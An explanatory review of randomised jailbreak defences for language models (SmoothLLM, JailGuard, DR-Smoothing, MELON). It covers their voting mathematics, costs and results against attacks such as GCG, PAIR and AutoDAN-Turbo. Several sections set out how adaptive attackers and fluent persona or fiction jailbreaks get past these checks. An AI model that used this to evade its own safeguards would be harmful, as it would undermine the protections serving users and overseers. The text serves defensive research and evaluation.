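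Mistakes by the judge can look like failures of the defence. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) noticed that models often responded to badly garbled prompts by saying that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Some judges count this harmless reply as a successful jailbreak. In some tests with four or fewer copies of the prompt, changing 20% of the characters therefore gave a higher measured attack success rate than changing fewer.

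A better judge requires more computation. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM performed better with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, than with phrase matching. This setup required an additional language model and about ten forward passes per prompt. Llama Guard is itself a neural network, so an attacker can try to fool it as well.

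### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM applies the majority vote to prompts:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, change a share $q$ of the characters at random. The defence can insert new characters, swap existing ones for others, or overwrite one continuous stretch.
3. Run the model on every copy and have a judge decide whether each answer is a jailbreak.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, return one of them. Otherwise, return one of the other answers.

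The vote counts only whether each answer is a jailbreak, so two harmless answers with completely different content count as agreeing. The defence alters the whole prompt because an attack string could be anywhere in it.

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on Vicuna and Llama 2, two open models from 2023. Without a defence, the GCG attack succeeded on about 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of each prompt with swapped characters. With only two copies and 10% of the characters swapped, the rates were 13.9% for Vicuna and 3.1% for Llama 2.

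The calculation of how well the vote should work assumes that an attack string is *k-unstable*, meaning that it fails if at least $k$ of its characters have changed and otherwise works. The number $k$ is analogous to an image's depth past the decision boundary, since a string with a larger $k$ still works after more of its characters have changed.

### How many copies the vote needs

Let α be the probability that a single altered copy does not produce a jailbreak. Ties count in the defender's favour, so the vote blocks the attack with probability

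$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

| Per-copy success of the defence, α | 1 copy | 2 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 62% | 59% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 15% | 5% |

With two copies, the attack has to work on both, which helps explain why one extra call to the model achieved so much. Using more than two copies helps only if α is above one half. In the bottom row, going from two copies to 20 reduces the defender's chance of success from 51% to 5%.

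The value of α depends on $k$ and on how many of the changes land in the attack string. In the GCG prompts for Llama 2, the string took up an average of 95 of the 168 characters. With swapped characters and a 100-character alphabet, the formula for α that Robey and colleagues derive gives:

| Changes that break the attack, $k$ | Share of characters changed | α | Attack blocked with 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
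| 5 | 5% | 50% | 62% |
| 5 | 10% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 5% | 0.8% | about 0% |
| 8 | 10% | 78% | 99% |

At 5%, the defence changes only eight characters in the whole prompt, so a string with $k = 8$ breaks only if all eight changes land in it. An attacker who knows the neighbourhood size can therefore aim for a string that tolerates a few more changes, and the defender must then damage every prompt more.

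Real attack strings do not all fail at an exact number of changes, so *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption: a small share ε of sufficiently altered copies may still succeed. If ε is 10%, the 78% in the last row becomes at least 70%, and the defence blocks the attack about 95% of the time with ten copies.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, derive a simpler condition. The vote is sure to succeed with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if

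$$\alpha \geq \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}}$$

For ten copies and a 95% success rate, this bound requires α to be at least 89%. Lin and colleagues call it tight, but calculating the sum exactly shows that about 70% is enough.

All these calculations assume that the attack is fragile, whereas the certificates from randomised smoothing hold for any model. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates lower bounds that cover every prompt within a set distance, which brings it closer to those certificates.

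### JailGuard

JailGuard flags a prompt when the model's answers to variants of it differ too much. By default it makes eight variants, each by one of three methods chosen at random: adding punctuation, translating the prompt and back, or inserting extra text. The insertions fall mostly in sentences that contain the prompt's most frequent words, because many jailbreaks repeat key phrases. JailGuard then represents each answer by the average of its word vectors and calculates how similar each answer is to all the others. If any two answers' similarity patterns differ by more than a threshold, it flags the prompt.

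It also flags the prompt if every answer is a refusal. Without this rule, if the changes broke the attack in all eight variants, the answers would all agree and the attack would pass.

On GPT-3.5, JailGuard detected 86.1% of text attacks, with a false alarm rate of 13.8%. The attacks included jailbreaks and prompt injections, and all had worked on the undefended model. In the same tests, the best version of SmoothLLM detected 45% of attacks, and the other figures that Zhang and colleagues report for it imply a false alarm rate of about 6%. SmoothLLM did badly partly because Zhang and colleagues identified blocked attacks by looking for refusal phrases. An injection that makes the model do a different, harmless task may not trigger a refusal.

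The results for JailGuard are probably somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose its threshold and mix of methods using 70% of the dataset, then reported results on all of it. Even at the reported rates, if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 1,600 would be for an actual attack.

Using more variants does not solve the false alarm problem. In a smaller test, raising the number from two to 32 increased the detection rate from 66% to 100%, but overall accuracy peaked between six and 14 variants for most methods. A single unusual pair of answers triggers the alarm, and eight answers form 28 pairs while 32 form 496. A question about which pole Antarctica is at caused a false alarm because a few answers gave the same fact in very different words. A request for group-chat names gets different answers every time, even when the prompt is unchanged.

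The adaptive test of JailGuard was limited. Zhang and colleagues added harmless text full of repeated words to 200 attack prompts, to draw the insertions away from the attack. Detection fell from 84% to 82.5% for the targeted insertion method and from 90% to 84% for a similar replacement method. They did not try the closest equivalent of OptMargin, which would be to search for prompts whose variants all produce similar harmful answers.

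### Why attacks in ordinary language survive

Many jailbreaks are fluent text, such as a fictional scenario or a persona for the model to adopt. The model complies because of what the text means, which stays the same after a few spelling mistakes or a good paraphrase.

The defender cannot simply make larger changes to prompts, because harmless prompts have to remain understandable. A change that preserves the meaning of an ordinary request usually preserves the meaning of an attack too. Such an attack keeps working across a wide region of nearby prompts, as a deep adversarial image does, but the attacker does not have to search for that region.

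Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested this with 100 single-turn jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The attacker could only submit prompts and did not know which defence was in use. SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt with 10% of the characters swapped, and semantic smoothing used seven rewrites. They also tested self-denoised smoothing, which hides 30% of the prompt, has the model fill in the gaps, and votes over seven such copies.

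| Defence | Attack success, Phi-4 | Attack success, Granite 4.1 | Average over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |

The other four models (Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6) refused all 100 attacks with no defence in place, so the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defence.

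SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 by 14 percentage points. Pratap and colleagues suggest that garbled text sometimes pushes a model that is close to complying past its refusal threshold. The evidence for the increase is weak. Its p-value is about 0.03, but they compared 30 combinations of model and defence, so chance could easily produce one or two results that extreme. The fall on Granite under self-denoised smoothing is much less likely to be chance. There is stronger evidence that the defences gave no consistent benefit, even against attacks that were not adapted to them.

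### Adaptive evaluations in 2025 and 2026

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 language-model defences. The attackers had either full access to the model, its answers with scores, or its answers alone. The attacks came from gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 people. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

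None of the 12 defences takes a vote over altered copies of a prompt, so these results include no attack success rate against SmoothLLM or similar defences. The closest is MELON, which protects AI agents from prompt injection by running the model twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless summarising task but keeps the outside text the agent has read. If both runs try to use the same tool in the same way, instructions in the outside text are probably the cause. MELON therefore flags agreement, unlike JailGuard, which flags disagreement.

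On Llama-3.3-70B, the automated search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about how MELON worked. When the attacker knew the design, the rate rose to 95%. The successful text took effect in the normal run but not in the second run. Comparing the two runs failed because the attacker could control how the model behaved in each.

Lin and colleagues tested perturbation-based defences adaptively. They used PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request using only the target's answers as feedback. In the unaware version, PAIR attacks the undefended model and then tries the resulting prompts on the defended one. In the adaptive version, it attacks the defended model from the start.

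DR-Smoothing, the paper's own defence, garbles each copy of the prompt, then has it rewritten as normal text before the model answers. "Learned" means a small network picks the type of rewrite for each prompt. Each cell gives the success rate of the non-adaptive attack, then that of the adaptive one.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 52% → 60% | 6% → 8% | 24% → 28% | 34% → 40% |
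| Semantic smoothing, random rewrites | 42% → 48% | 6% → 8% | 26% → 26% | 28% → 34% |
| Semantic smoothing, learned | 22% → 28% | 4% → 4% | 14% → 16% | 24% → 22% |
| DR-Smoothing, learned | 20% → 22% | 2% → 2% | 10% → 12% | 12% → 16% |

Without a defence, PAIR succeeded 98%, 12%, 32% and 56% of the time on the four models. SmoothLLM therefore made little difference on Qwen2.5, even against the attack that was not designed to evade it.

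The adaptive PAIR figures are much lower than the rates above 90% in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but much of the difference is probably because PAIR is a weak attack. AutoDAN-Turbo, a stronger attack that combines several jailbreaking strategies, was not adapted to SmoothLLM but still succeeded against it on 24% of requests to Llama 2, 53% to Qwen2.5 and 56% to GPT-3.5. The adaptive PAIR figures therefore understate the risk on those three models. All four models are also far behind current ones.

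Lin and colleagues used only black-box attacks because the defences have no usable gradient. An attacker can still replace the vote with a smoother function, as with votes over images. Robey and colleagues had tried this in their own adaptive test. They ran GCG against a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM and used the resulting strings on the real defence, but these were no more effective than ordinary GCG strings.

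That failure is weak evidence about other kinds of attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable and generally recommends methods that work directly on text. On a selected set of scenarios, its automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. No comparable published trial has tested the search or human attackers against a SmoothLLM-style vote on a current model, so the vote's worst-case failure rate is unknown.

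### What the checks cost

SmoothLLM multiplies the number of model calls by $N$. The similar procedure in DR-Smoothing took 7.7 seconds per prompt with ten copies and 1.6 seconds with two, compared with 0.7 seconds for the model alone. JailGuard's eight variants used up to 4,000 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), which cost about one cent per prompt at GPT-3.5 prices.

Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker does most of the computation, since GCG makes about 256,000 queries to produce one string and SmoothLLM usually needs 20 or fewer to check a prompt. But, as with votes over images, the defender has to run the check on every input, and an attacker can reuse a string that works. The public jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected require no search.

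SmoothLLM also lowers the quality of harmless answers, because the user receives an answer to a damaged copy of the prompt. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%, and the model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Tasks with exact instructions suffer more. Lin and colleagues measured how often models followed instructions such as writing only in lowercase:

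| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 17.0% | 31.3% | 44.0% |
| Semantic smoothing, learned | 30.9% | 56.2% | 58.7% |
| DR-Smoothing, learned | 33.6% | 58.0% | 61.2% |

A defence can avoid some of this loss by using the altered copies only for the vote and then answering the original prompt. Robey and colleagues report that a version of this idea restored full performance on the instruction-following test. But as printed, their rule answers the original prompt whenever at least one copy fails to produce a jailbreak. If the attack works on the original prompt, this would return the harmful answer, so the description probably contains a mistake. DR-Smoothing answers the original prompt only if the model complied with most of the copies, and otherwise returns a refusal.

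### Use by developers

It is unclear whether any current developer runs an agreement check on live prompts. Google DeepMind has tested one ingredient, paraphrasing, among the defences evaluated for Gemini in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), but a single paraphrase involves no vote or comparison. The attackers in these tests could see either the model's answers alone or the answers with some information about their probabilities.

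Shi and colleagues found that small adjustments to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well against a fixed set of attacks. For Gemini 2.5, they describe training the model on attacks generated by their own automated tests, and recommend combining this training with defences at other levels of the system. The public version of Gemini 2.0 also had guardrails outside the model, which they left out of their tests.
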